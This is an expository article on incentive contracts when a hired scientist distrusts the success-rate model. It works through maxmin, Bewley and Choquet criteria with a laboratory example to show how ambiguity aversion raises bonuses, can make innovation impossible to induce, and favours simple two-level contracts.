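# Incentive contracts for an agent who distrusts the model: why ambiguity aversion can make innovation too expensive

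## The contracting problem and three kinds of uncertainty

An incentive contract ties pay to results, usually because the person who pays for a project, the principal, cannot observe the actions of the person who carries it out, the agent. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The agent bears the effort and the principal collects most of the benefit, so the contract has to make the productive action worthwhile for the agent.

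Suppose a materials laboratory hires a scientist to find a new compound. He can run the established protocol, which takes no special effort and sometimes works, or try an unproven method that is harder but may work more often. At the end of the year, the laboratory sees whether it has a compound but not which method he used, and failure looks much the same with either method. *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts* (Mudekereza, 2026) studies such a laboratory when the scientist doubts the models behind the project. His doubts can raise the pay he needs, sometimes beyond what the laboratory can afford and sometimes beyond what any contract can offer. We first consider a scientist who has no doubts.

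### Hidden action and the two constraints

Hidden action, also called moral hazard, can arise even when the principal watches the agent. The principal may still be unable to describe the right action in advance, or to prove in court which action the agent took, according to *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize. In either case, no enforceable contract can specify the action. Pay can depend only on an outcome that is both observable and verifiable, in the terms of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The notes also assume full commitment, meaning the principal will not rewrite the contract later, even if both sides would gain.

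Assuming that outcomes can be verified is a strong assumption for research. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses a researcher as its example of a hard case, because nobody may be able to specify the invention beforehand or verify its quality afterwards. Who owns the invention can then matter more than what bonus the contract promises. The theory of incentive pay applies to projects where success is clear enough to base pay on, such as making a compound that conducts electricity without resistance at a stated temperature.

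Suppose the routine action succeeds with probability p = 0.3 at no effort cost, and the innovative action succeeds with probability θ = 0.6 at an effort cost of k = 1. Success is worth V to the laboratory and failure is worth nothing. The contract pays the scientist a fixed amount f whatever happens and a bonus b on success. His outside option is worth zero. To get him to innovate, the contract must satisfy two constraints. The incentive constraint requires that, under the contract, he value innovating at least as highly as taking the routine action. The participation constraint requires that he value the contract at least as highly as his outside option.

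The usual method for finding the best contract comes from *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983). Most earlier analyses had replaced the incentive constraint with the condition that a small change in effort brings the agent no gain. James Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut is generally invalid, because an action can meet the condition without being the agent's best choice. Grossman and Hart instead compare each action with all the alternatives, and they solve the problem in two steps. The first step finds, for each action, the contract that induces it at the lowest expected pay. The second subtracts this pay from the action's benefit and picks the action that leaves the principal the most. If no contract can induce an action, its cost counts as infinite and the principal rules it out.

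A change of variables makes the first step manageable. Suppose the agent's utility is the utility of his pay minus the disutility of his effort. The principal can then choose the utility of the agent's pay after each outcome and work out the wages from that. Both constraints are linear in these utilities. If the agent is risk-averse, each further unit of utility requires a larger wage increase than the last, so the expected wage bill is a convex function of the utilities. Minimising a convex function under linear constraints is a well-understood problem. The agent's doubts about the project affect this first step because they change how he values a contract, and therefore the constraints, but they do not change the principal's benefit from a success.

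### What innovation costs when the agent trusts the model

Consider first a scientist who is risk-neutral, so that he cares only about expected pay, and who believes the 0.6. The incentive constraint is

f + θb − k ≥ f + pb, or b ≥ k/(θ − p) = 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33.

The fixed payment f doesn't affect his choice, because he receives it whichever method he uses. Only the bonus can motivate him, and only because the new method raises his chance of earning it by 30 percentage points. The bonus must therefore be more than three times the effort cost to offset the effort.

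The cost of this to the laboratory depends on the least it may pay after a failure. With no lower limit, it can set f at −1, so that the scientist in effect puts down a deposit of 1 and receives 3.33 if the project succeeds. His expected pay is 0.6 × 3.33 − 1 = 1, which just covers his effort. The laboratory nets 0.6V − 1 from innovation and 0.3V from the routine, so the smallest V at which innovation is worthwhile, the affordability threshold, is 3.33. The threshold would be the same if the laboratory could see the method and paid 1 for using it, so hidden action does not raise it in this case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the general version, a franchise contract under which a risk-neutral agent with enough money pays a fixed fee and keeps everything the project earns, and so weighs costs against benefits as an owner would.

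Scientists do not usually pay a deposit to work, so suppose the contract must respect limited liability, the rule that the agent's pay can never fall below some minimum, here zero. The laboratory must then set f = 0, and the bonus of 3.33 brings expected pay to 0.6 × 3.33 = 2, twice the cost of the effort. Economists call the excess over that cost a rent. The scientist receives it because he could run the old protocol and collect the bonus 30 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.3 × 3.33 = 1 to him, and he will innovate only if doing so leaves him at least as well off.

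Innovation is now profitable when 0.6V − 2 ≥ 0.3V, so the threshold is 6.67, or θk/(θ − p)² in symbols. The gap between the two success rates is squared because a narrower gap both raises the bonus required and reduces the number of extra successes that fund it. If both parties put θ at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the threshold would rise to 12.5.

Some worthwhile projects fall between the two thresholds. At V = 5, innovation yields 3 in expected output for an effort cost of 1, a net gain of 2, while the routine yields 1.5. But the laboratory would keep only 1 from innovation after paying the scientist 2, so it chooses the routine.

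Risk aversion adds a further cost. A risk-averse agent values an uncertain wage below its expected amount, even when he knows the odds exactly. The laboratory can bear the risk more easily than he can, so a flat salary would be efficient if it did not also remove his incentive to innovate. The contract therefore has to expose him to risk, and the laboratory has to compensate him for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences values such an agent's position as expected pay, minus effort cost, minus half of r times the variance of pay, where r measures his risk aversion.

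In the running example, the variance of pay is 0.24b² under the new method and 0.21b² under the old, so innovating is slightly riskier. With r = 0.2, the smallest sufficient bonus therefore rises to 3.45, and at that bonus the risk costs the scientist 0.29. If penalties are possible, the laboratory must add this 0.29 to the effort cost, which brings expected pay to 1.29. Under limited liability, the scientist's rent already more than covers the risk, so risk aversion raises the laboratory's cost only through the slightly larger bonus.

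| Agent and rule on pay | Pay after failure | Pay after success | Expected pay | Affordability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, penalties allowed | −1.00 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| Risk-averse (r = 0.2), penalties allowed | −0.79 | 2.67 | 1.29 | 4.29 |
| Risk-neutral, limited liability | 0 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 6.67 |
| Risk-averse (r = 0.2), limited liability | 0 | 3.45 | 2.07 | 6.91 |

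Mirrlees found one way to avoid the trade-off between risk and incentives. If an outcome would almost never follow the right action, the principal can attach a drastic penalty to it, and an agent who takes that action will hardly ever be penalised. But a penalty for failure would often fall on a scientist who used the new method, because it fails 40 per cent of the time.

These contracts all rest on statistical inference. A success is twice as likely under the new method as under the old, and a failure is a little over half as likely, so the laboratory pays for success as evidence that the scientist innovated. Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle generalises this idea. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it, pay should depend on an additional signal if and only if the signal carries information about the agent's action that the existing measure lacks. But this inference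 needs probabilities. The laboratory can estimate them for the old protocol from years of runs, but nobody has tried the new method, so the figure of 0.6 is at best the output of a simulation or the judgement of an experienced colleague.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

A scientist may treat such a figure in different ways. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) separates three layers of uncertainty, following a classification it credits to *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016). Risk is uncertainty about the outcome when the agent works with a single, fully specified probability. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several listed probability models is correct, assuming that one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that none of the listed models is correct.

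A scientist who is sure that the new method works 60 per cent of the time faces only risk. If one account of the chemistry implies a success rate of 50 per cent and another implies 70 per cent, and he cannot tell which is right, he also faces ambiguity. If he suspects that both accounts are wrong, he faces misspecification as well.

The distinction between risk and ambiguity comes mostly from a thought experiment in Ellsberg's (1961) *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both choices. If they prefer the first urn when red wins, they must think red has less than an even chance in the second. Black would then have a better than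 even chance there, so they should prefer the second urn when black wins.

Ellsberg's better-known version uses only one urn, with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. For the same prize, many people would rather bet on red, which they know has a one in three chance, than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which they know has a two in three chance, than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is likelier than black, but the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins under both of its bets.

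The pattern contradicts the theory Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if they assigned one definite probability to every event and maximised expected utility. Under one axiom, the sure-thing principle, a person choosing between two bets ignores any event on which both pay the same. In the 90-ball urn, that event is drawing a yellow ball, so changing yellow from a losing colour to a winning one in both bets should not affect which bet a person prefers. For many people, it reverses the preference.

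Scholars still dispute whether such people are making a mistake. A follower of Savage can say they would correct themselves on reflection. Ellsberg thought the behaviour was deliberate and orderly, and that a simple rule could describe it. Formenti goes further and considers it defensible as a norm, at least when the stakes are high. A laboratory writing a contract can leave the question open. It has to motivate the scientist it has hired, and if he avoids unknown odds, his pay must account for that, whether or not he is making a mistake.

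Ambiguity raises the cost of innovation only if the scientist is averse to it, meaning that he values an uncertain success rate at less than its average. Suppose he gives equal weight to the rates 0.5 and 0.7. If he follows Savage, he averages them to 0.6 and innovates for the same bonus of 3.33 as before. His risk aversion makes no difference here, because the chance of winning a single bonus is 0.6 whether it comes from one model or from an average of two. A scientist who is averse to ambiguity may therefore want more money for work whose odds he does not know, even if he has no risk aversion.

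Ellsberg's urns don't involve the third kind of uncertainty. The 90-ball urn has one of exactly 61 possible splits of black and yellow balls, and the person betting can list them all. In a research project, the true explanation may not be on the researcher's list. Mudekereza illustrates the difference with LK-99, a material that researchers claimed in 2023 was a room-temperature superconductor. In his stylised account, a laboratory draws up a "roadmap", a set of candidate models with a weight on each, based on the mechanism that was supposed to make the material work. The scientist follows it and gets an early success. He then checks the cause and traces the result to an impurity, a by-product of the process that can produce the same pattern of performance. Before the check, he might have wondered whether the proposed mechanism would succeed half the time or seven times in ten. Every rate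 he considered presupposed that mechanism, so changing the weights could not have led him to the impurity.

Classical statistical decision theory, following Abraham Wald, generally set this possibility aside by assuming that the true model is among those the decision maker has written down. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its decision maker has a set of "structured" models, each with a scientific rationale, and fears that none is correct. He therefore also considers "unstructured" models, which have no such rationale and serve only to show what could go wrong, and he gives them less influence the further they lie from the structured set. The paper cites the statistician George Box's view that all models are wrong and that a scientist should look for the errors that matter.

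A usable account of distrust has to allow for degrees, because treating misspecification as ambiguity and adding the missing models to the list doesn't work. In the running example, there are only two outcomes, so a model of the new method is a success rate, and the complete list is every number from 0 to 1. A cautious agent who takes the whole list seriously, and treats no rate as more credible than another, has to consider a rate of zero, at which no bonus is worth any effort. Hansen and Marinacci make the general point that if one allows too many ways for a model to be wrong, little of value can be said about the decision.

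If the laboratory persuades the scientist to discard every model but one, his ambiguity disappears, because he no longer has to choose between models. He may still fear misspecification, since the remaining model may be wrong too. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent treat ambiguity as doubt about the prior, which is the weight a person puts on each model. They treat misspecification as doubt about the likelihoods, which are the probabilities that each model assigns to outcomes. A person may have either doubt without the other. The scientist in Mudekereza's model has only the second, because he accepts the laboratory's weights as a fair summary of its experience but distrusts each of the models. If he trusted the models as well, the one-period version of the problem would reduce to that of Grossman and Hart.

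On Formenti's reading, a person who faces only ambiguity expects that enough further information would settle his beliefs on one of the listed models. A person who fears misspecification doesn't necessarily expect this. A scientist who faces only ambiguity will therefore read a surprising result as a reason to shift weight among the listed models, while one who fears misspecification may read it as a reason to trust the whole list less.

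Most of the theory assumes that the agent has these doubts and the principal trusts the model. Mudekereza justifies this by noting that the principal designed the roadmap, and quotes earlier work arguing that she owns the technology and can judge more precisely how effort turns into output. The assumption suits a firm with long experience of similar projects better than it suits a funder of basic research. But it keeps the calculations simple, because the laboratory still uses θ = 0.6 to work out what a contract will cost, while the scientist uses a lower value to decide what the contract is worth to him.

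Write θ̃ for the success rate at which a pessimistic scientist in effect values the new method. As long as he does not doubt the routine, the reward he perceives for innovating is

(θ̃ − p)b, which is less than (θ − p)b whenever θ̃ is below θ.

The decision criteria that formalise pessimism differ mainly in how they determine θ̃. Some use the worst rate on the list, some give the bad rates extra weight, and some distort a single model. The same discount appears in richer settings. In *Moral Hazard, Dynamic Incentives, and Ambiguous Perceptions* (2021), which models a contract that runs over time, imprecise information about the technology lowers the agent's value by one additional term. This term reflects his worst case, and its coefficient measures how imprecise the information is. In Mudekereza's model, the discount also depends on the contract. A larger bonus gives the scientist more to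 lose from a failure, so he puts more weight on failure, and part of the added incentive is lost.

Even with a fixed discount, the contract that worked for the trusting scientist fails. At a bonus of 3.33 and a θ̃ of 0.5, the perceived reward is 0.2 × 3.33 = 0.67, which is less than the effort cost of 1, so he stays with the old protocol.

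## What a bonus costs when the agent sees a range of success rates

A scientist who judges the new method by a success rate of 0.5 turns down a bonus of 3.33. He may use that rate because it is the lowest in a range he considers possible. Suppose he has heard several accounts of the chemistry that put the success rate anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and he has no opinion on which is right. The laboratory still works with θ = 0.6. If ε is the half-width of the scientist's range, he considers every rate from θ − ε to θ + ε. Both sides know that the old protocol succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

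### Judging a choice by its worst model

Under the maxmin criterion, a person values a choice by its expected utility under the worst model in a set. If u is his utility and C is the set of models he considers,

value of a choice = minimum, over all models P in C, of the expected value of u under P.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives this rule from axioms about preferences, much as Savage had derived expected utility. Most of the axioms are standard, such as that a person can rank any two options and ranks them consistently. The two that matter most are uncertainty aversion and certainty independence. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's urn with unknown proportions, a bet on red and a bet on black look equally good, but splitting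 the stake between them pays the same whichever colour is drawn, so a person who dislikes unknown odds prefers the split. Certainty independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff never reverses the preference between them. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any third option, including uncertain ones, which rules out a preference for hedging.

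Under certainty independence, adding the same fixed payment to two options doesn't change which one the scientist prefers. A salary therefore can't motivate him, so only the bonus can, as was the case when he trusted the model.

It is harder to say what belongs in the set C. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) acknowledge the common complaint that judging by the worst case is unreasonable if the set holds everything the hard evidence permits. So ε is better read as the range the scientist acts on, which reflects both how little he knows and how cautious he is. The criterion does not separate the two, so a bold scientist with poor evidence and a timid one with good evidence may have the same ε, in which case they will need the same bonus.

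### The bonus and the ambiguity premium

A positive bonus makes failure the bad outcome, so the worst model for innovation is the one with the lowest success rate, θ − ε. The incentive constraint becomes

f + (θ − ε)b − k ≥ f + pb, or b ≥ k/(θ − ε − p).

With ε = 0.1 the bonus is 1/0.2 = 5, and with ε = 0.2 it is 1/0.1 = 10. Raising ε from 0 to 0.1 adds 1.67 to the bonus, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 5. Each increase narrows the gap in the denominator by 0.1, which raises the bonus more when the gap is already small.

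If the laboratory may charge for failure, it sets f so that the contract is just acceptable at the worst rate: f = k − (θ − ε)b. The laboratory believes θ, however, so by its own reckoning it pays

f + θb = k + εb.

The extra εb is the ambiguity premium. At ε = 0.1, the scientist puts down a deposit of 1.50 and receives 5 if the project succeeds. He counts on a net payment of 0.5 × 5 − 1.50 = 1, which exactly covers his effort, while the laboratory expects to pay 0.6 × 5 − 1.50 = 1.50. The laboratory pays the additional 0.50 because it values the bonus at 3 and the scientist values it at only 2.50. The premium does not depend on risk aversion. A larger ε raises the premium directly and also requires a larger bonus, so doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the premium from 0.50 to 2.

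The affordability threshold turns out to be simple. Innovation pays when θV − (k + εb) ≥ pV. At the smallest sufficient bonus, k = (θ − ε − p)b, so k + εb = (θ − p)b, and the condition reduces to V ≥ b. The threshold is therefore

V = k/(θ − ε − p).

The laboratory would use the same threshold if it believed the success rate was θ − ε, so it decides whether to attempt the new method as if it shared the scientist's pessimism.

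That equivalence fails under limited liability. With f = 0, expected pay is θb and the threshold is θb/(θ − p), which is 2b in the example. Expected pay now consists of the effort cost k, the ambiguity premium εb, and the scientist's rent pb. At ε = 0.1 these are 1, 0.50 and 1.50, for a total of 3, and the threshold is 10. If both parties believed the success rate was 0.5, expected pay would be lower, at 2.50, but the threshold would be higher, at 12.5, because the laboratory would expect effort to add only 20 successes per hundred attempts instead of 30.

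| ε | Range for the new method | Bonus | Ambiguity premium | Threshold, penalties allowed | Threshold, limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | none works | – | none | none |

### Too expensive, and impossible at any price

The last two rows of the table show different kinds of failure. With ε = 0.2, penalties allowed and a success worth V = 8, a bonus of 10 would get the scientist to innovate. But the laboratory would keep 0.6 × 8 − 3 = 1.80, compared with 2.40 from the routine, so the project is too expensive. If V were 12, the laboratory would keep 4.20 from innovation and 3.60 from the routine, so it would go ahead.

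At ε = 0.3, no bonus can induce the scientist to innovate, however large V is. The new method's worst success rate is now 0.3, the same as the old protocol's, so a positive bonus adds equally to both options and never makes up for the effort of innovating. Paying for failure, with b negative, makes the new method even less attractive, because the scientist's worst case for it becomes a success rate of 0.9.

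Dumav and Khan (2018) give the general test in *Moral Hazard with Non-Additive Uncertainty*. Under maxmin, a principal can induce a costly action only if every less costly action has at least one model in its belief set that the costly action's set lacks. To see why, suppose every model the agent considers possible for the routine is also one he considers possible for the innovation. Then, under any contract, his worst-case expected utility before subtracting effort is no higher from innovating than from the routine. Innovating also takes more effort, so he prefers the routine. This holds however much the principal can pay, so a larger bonus cannot induce him to innovate.

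This impossibility depends entirely on the bottom of the range. No bonus can persuade a scientist who considers rates from 0.3 to 0.9 or one who considers rates from 0.3 to 0.6, though the first has far more reason for hope. Dumav and Khan also study a criterion, due to Leonid Hurwicz, that takes a weighted average of the worst case and the best. If the worst case gets three-quarters of the weight, then at ε = 0.3 the scientist values the new method at 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a bonus of 6.67 is enough. Even for the widest symmetric range the example allows, from 0.2 to 1, the required bonus is 10. The project is therefore impossible at ε = 0.3 only if the scientist gives the best case no weight at all, while milder ambiguity aversion makes it costly.

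### Weights that do not add up to one

Paolo Ghirardato had studied hidden action under ambiguity in an unpublished 1994 paper, *Agency Theory with Non-Additive Uncertainty*. He used Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, in which a person's weights on events, together called a capacity, need not sum to one. For the new method, the scientist might give success a weight of 0.5 and failure a weight of 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. He values a contract by treating the lowest payment as certain and adding each increase above it, multiplied by the weight of the event in which he receives it. A contract that pays f after failure and f + b after success is worth f + 0.5b to him if b is positive. If b is negative, the lower payment comes with success, and the contract is worth f + 0.7b.

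Maxmin assigns the same values over the range 0.5 to 0.7. The two approaches agree because, when a capacity is convex, Choquet expected utility equals the lowest expected value among all probability distributions that give each event at least its capacity. Convexity roughly means that a combined event gets at least as much weight as its separate parts get in total. Much of what Ghirardato found therefore carries over to maxmin.

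Ghirardato's most surprising result is that under ambiguity the best contract may pay more for failure than for success. In the standard model with two actions and two outcomes, the agent earns more for success because success is better evidence of effort. Under ambiguity, an agent who is paid more for success judges the contract by the lowest success rate in his range, and one who is paid more for failure judges it by the highest. If the old protocol is more ambiguous than the new method, a reward for failure makes him assume a high success rate for the old protocol. He then sees little chance of earning the reward with it and may prefer the new method. This can't happen in the running example, where everyone knows p. A laboratory also seems unlikely to offer such a contract, because a scientist who earns more by failing can easily fail on purpose, a possibility the two-action model leaves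 out.

Contracts of this kind can also arise without ambiguity. *Optimal contracts when the players think differently* (2025) models a principal and an agent who each hold one precise belief, but whose beliefs can differ. Pay rises with output as usual when the agent is more optimistic, but it may not when the principal is more optimistic, as the laboratory is here.

### Requiring every model to agree

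A maxmin agent can always rank two options, even when the better one depends on the model. Under Bewley preferences, which Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, an agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every model in his set, and otherwise he cannot rank them.

Gilboa and colleagues show that one person can follow both Bewley's unanimity rule and maxmin. They distinguish choices he could convince others are right from choices that others could not convince him are wrong. The unanimity rule describes the first kind, but it leaves some options unranked, and he still has to choose between them. Suppose he never contradicts the unanimity ranking and is otherwise cautious, taking a sure thing over an uncertain one whenever unanimity doesn't favour the uncertain one. Then, under some standard conditions, he behaves according to maxmin with the same set of models.

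For a principal this gap is a problem, because an agent who can't rank two actions may take either. Rigotti (2001), in *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model*, asks what contract leaves no doubt about the agent's choice. He gives the agent a separate set of beliefs for each action and proposes two rules. The stricter one has two requirements:

- The wanted action must be at least as good as the outside option under every belief the agent attaches to that action.
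- The wanted action must be at least as good as each alternative for every pairing of a belief about the one with a belief about the other.

In practice, the worst case of the wanted action has to match the best case of everything else. While p is known, this makes no difference, since the old protocol has only one case and the bonus is again k/(θ − ε − p). The rules part ways once both actions are uncertain. Let the scientist think that the old protocol succeeds at a rate between 0.2 and 0.4 and the new method at a rate between 0.5 and 0.7, so ε = 0.1 for each. At a bonus of 5, innovating is worth between 1.50 and 2.50 to him after effort, before any fixed payment, and the routine is worth between 1 and 2. A maxmin scientist compares 1.50 with 1 and innovates. A Bewley scientist sees two overlapping intervals and has no ranking. Only when

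0.5b − 1 ≥ 0.4b, or b ≥ 10,

is innovation at least as good in every pairing. Under maxmin the constraint is 0.5b − 1 ≥ 0.2b, so 3.33 is enough. The maxmin scientist's bonus has gone back to what it was when he trusted the model, because he now marks the old protocol down by as much as the new one.

Rigotti then proves that if the belief sets of two actions share any element, the principal cannot implement the costlier one. Suppose some contract did induce the costly action, and let δ be a distribution of outcomes that belongs to both sets. The stricter rule must hold for every pairing, including δ with itself. Expected pay is then the same on both sides and cancels, so the costly action would have to cost no more than the cheap one, which is a contradiction. In the example, the ranges meet once ε reaches 0.15. At ε = 0.2 they run from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.4 to 0.8, and no bonus will induce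 a Bewley scientist to take the costly action, whereas a maxmin scientist still needs only 3.33. Dumav and Khan's two tests differ in the same way, since maxmin preferences require only that the cheap action's set not lie inside the costly one's, while Bewley preferences require that the two sets not share any element.

Rigotti's rule is strict partly because it compares the new method's lowest success rate with the old protocol's highest. That is sensible if the scientist's doubts about the two are unrelated. But if he is unsure about something that affects both equally, such as the quality of the furnace, the two rates move together. The new method's rate is then 0.3 higher under every account he considers, and comparing the actions account by account would bring the bonus back to 3.33. A laboratory would therefore want to know whether his doubts concern the method or the conditions he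 works under.

### Inertia, and what counts as standing still

Bewley added the assumption that people who cannot rank their options stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every model. He called this inertia. Rigotti takes the status quo to be the agent's outside option, what he would do without the principal's offer, and this yields his more lenient rule. The contract must still make the wanted action acceptable under every belief, but that action no longer has to beat each alternative. Inertia keeps the agent from choosing an alternative if, under at least one belief about it, the contract would leave him no better off than his outside option.

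With both rates uncertain by 0.1, the laboratory can use a deposit to deter a scientist who plans to use the old protocol. Innovation must be worthwhile at its lowest success rate, so f + 0.5b − 1 ≥ 0. The old protocol must pay no more than the outside option at its lowest rate, so f + 0.2b ≤ 0. The cheapest contract that satisfies both conditions has b = 3.33 and f = −0.67, which is a deposit of 0.67. A scientist who signs it and uses the old protocol only breaks even on average at that protocol's lowest rate, so inertia keeps him from signing with that plan.

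The whole contract, including the bonus, is the same as under maxmin. Rigotti points out, in an example with equal imprecision for both actions, that doubt then changes only the fixed payment, not the bonus. The deposit shrinks from 1 to 0.67 to 0.33 as ε rises from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2. Inertia also allows a contract to work in cases where the ranges overlap and it would otherwise fail, including one Rigotti considers natural, in which a worker understands the effects of hard work better than those of slacking.

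| Scientist's rule (both rates uncertain by 0.1) | Bonus, penalties allowed | Expected pay, penalties allowed | Threshold, penalties allowed | Threshold, limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bewley without inertia | 10 | 2.00 | 6.67 | 20 |
| Bewley with inertia | 3.33 | 1.33 | 4.44 | 20 |
| Maxmin | 3.33 | 1.33 | 4.44 | 6.67 |

In the last column, limited liability prevents the laboratory from taking a deposit, and inertia no longer helps. Any positive bonus makes signing up and running the old protocol better than the outside option of zero under every model, because the protocol takes no effort and succeeds at least a fifth of the time. Inertia then gives the scientist no reason to avoid the old protocol, so the laboratory must again offer a bonus of 10. Inertia would help again if his outside option were good enough. With an alternative job worth 0.67 to him, a bonus of 3.33 and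 no deposit would satisfy both conditions.

There is evidence that people do stay put. Rigotti cites William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who found a marked status quo bias in experiments on investing an inheritance, and a study by John Ameriks and Stephen Zeldes in which almost half of savers made no change to their portfolios in nine years. These findings don't establish what the status quo is for an employee. The outside option is a reasonable choice for someone deciding whether to join a firm. For a scientist who already works at the laboratory and has run the old protocol every day for five years, the status quo is more naturally the protocol. Inertia would then work against the laboratory, because he would switch only if the new method were better in every pairing, which again means a bonus of 10. A theory that depends on inertia therefore has to specify what the agent is doing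 when the offer arrives, and that will vary by employer.

### Why a flat wage and a single bonus

With only two outcomes, every contract is a flat wage plus a bonus. Most projects have more than two. A compound can conduct well, or poorly, or only when very cold, and the standard theory may prescribe a different payment for each result, with payments that change whenever the assumed probabilities change. But Rigotti observes that many real contracts consist of a salary and a year-end bonus. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström suggested in 1987 that contracts are simple because they must perform well in a wider range of circumstances than the theory considers. Rigotti's main result formalizes this idea. When the agent has two actions to choose from, the unique best contract for inducing the costly one divides all outcomes into two groups and pays the same amount for every outcome within a group,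 with or without inertia.

Suppose, for example, that success can be modest or great. The laboratory thinks the new method gives failure, modest success and great success with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The scientist thinks each of these could be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, provided they sum to one. Both agree that the old protocol gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15.

Suppose the laboratory pays 5 for either kind of success. The scientist's worst case is a total success rate of 0.5, so he values the bonus at 2.50 under the new method and 1.50 under the old, and the difference just covers his effort. If the laboratory instead pays 4 for a modest success and 6 for a great one, its own expected cost is still 3, and the bonus is still worth 1.50 under the old method. But the scientist's worst case now also makes great successes less likely than modest ones, with probabilities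 of 0.2 and 0.3. He values the bonus under the new method at 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.40, and he stays with the old method because the gain of 0.90 doesn't cover his effort.

Each further distinction between payments in the contract gives a pessimistic agent something else to assume the worst about, and a risk-neutral agent gains nothing in return. Merging two payments removes the resulting loss, so the principal keeps merging until only two are left. She has to stop there because a single payment for every outcome gives the agent no incentive.

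The theorem requires two assumptions about beliefs. The agent's set of beliefs about each action must contain exactly the distributions consistent with some convex capacity, the tool Ghirardato used. And the principal's belief must lie strictly inside that set, so that for each outcome the agent considers some probability lower than hers. This second assumption creates the disagreement that lets her gain by flattening pay. If they agreed on a precise probability for some outcome under each action, and that probability depended on the action, she could base pay on that outcome alone. Rigotti shows that her costs would then be no higher than if she could see the agent's action.

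The theorem doesn't specify how to divide the outcomes into the two groups, and with N outcomes there are up to 2 to the power N ways to do it. If the agent has M actions instead of two, the same reasoning guarantees only that the contract has at most M payment levels. To get back to two, Rigotti needs conditions like those that make pay rise with output in the standard model. He also assumes that the agent is risk-neutral. *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2011) extends the result to mildly risk-averse agents, whose utility functions have limited curvature. The restriction to mild risk aversion makes sense because a strongly risk-averse agent gives the principal a reason to grade pay finely, according to how much each result reveals about his effort, and at some point that reason should outweigh the gain from simplicity.

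Dumav and Khan ask whether a two-level contract can get the agent to take the action the principal wants, not whether it is the cheapest contract that can. Their contracts pay a bonus if output exceeds a cutoff and nothing otherwise, and output can take any value in an interval. They find that such contracts work under maxmin, Hurwicz's mixture of worst and best cases, and Bewley preferences, given similar conditions in each case. For maxmin, more effort must raise the worst-case chance of clearing any cutoff, but the proportional increase must be no larger than the proportional increase in the cost of effort. Returns to effort must also diminish. Otherwise, a bonus large enough to keep the agent from slacking might lead him to choose a costlier action than the principal wants. Dumav and Khan suggest that two-level contracts may also be optimal across these criteria, but they do not prove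 it.

In *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), the combination of ambiguity and maxmin also leads to simple designs. The agent in that paper understands the technology but is unsure which payment goes with which result, because the principal has deliberately left that vague.

### Why selling the project no longer works

If the scientist trusted the model and had enough money, the laboratory could avoid the hidden-action problem by selling him the project. Let V = 10. The project is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to a scientist who believes the success rate of 0.6. The laboratory would also keep 5 if it employed him, so the two can agree on a price.

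A maxmin scientist with ε = 0.1 and no doubts about the old protocol values the project at 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so he will pay at most 4. If the laboratory keeps the project and offers him a bonus of 5, it expects revenue of 6 and a wage bill of 1.50, so it won't sell for less than 4.50. In general, the laboratory's lowest price exceeds the scientist's highest by ε(V − b), which is positive whenever innovation is worth paying for.

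The expression also explains why a sale fails. A sale would make the scientist's stake in success equal to V, the full value of success, but a stake of b is enough to motivate him. He discounts any exposure above b and the laboratory doesn't, so the laboratory should keep it. Rigotti proves the corresponding result for Bewley preferences with inertia, showing that no price is acceptable to both sides even though the agent is risk-neutral and has unlimited wealth. In the standard model, hidden action causes a loss only if the agent is risk-averse or short of money, whereas here his doubt about the success rate is enough to cause one.

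Rigotti sees this as the beginning of a theory of the firm, in the spirit of Frank Knight's 1921 account of the entrepreneur. The owner treats the odds of success as known, while the worker cannot assess them, so the owner holds the claim to the profits and the worker earns wages and a bonus.

### Does the principal know better?

All this assumes that the laboratory has one precise belief and the scientist has many. Rigotti defends the assumption with the example of a newly hired worker who has never seen the production process, which the owner knows in detail. The worker cannot tell how much his own effort matters compared with luck and the work of colleagues. Rigotti adds that he gives the principal a single belief for tractability, and that most of the analysis would still hold if she had several, as long as she had fewer doubts than the agent.

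This assumption fits badly when a firm hires a chemist to try an unproven synthesis because he understands it better than anyone else there. But some of the theory's results depend on the assumption more than others.

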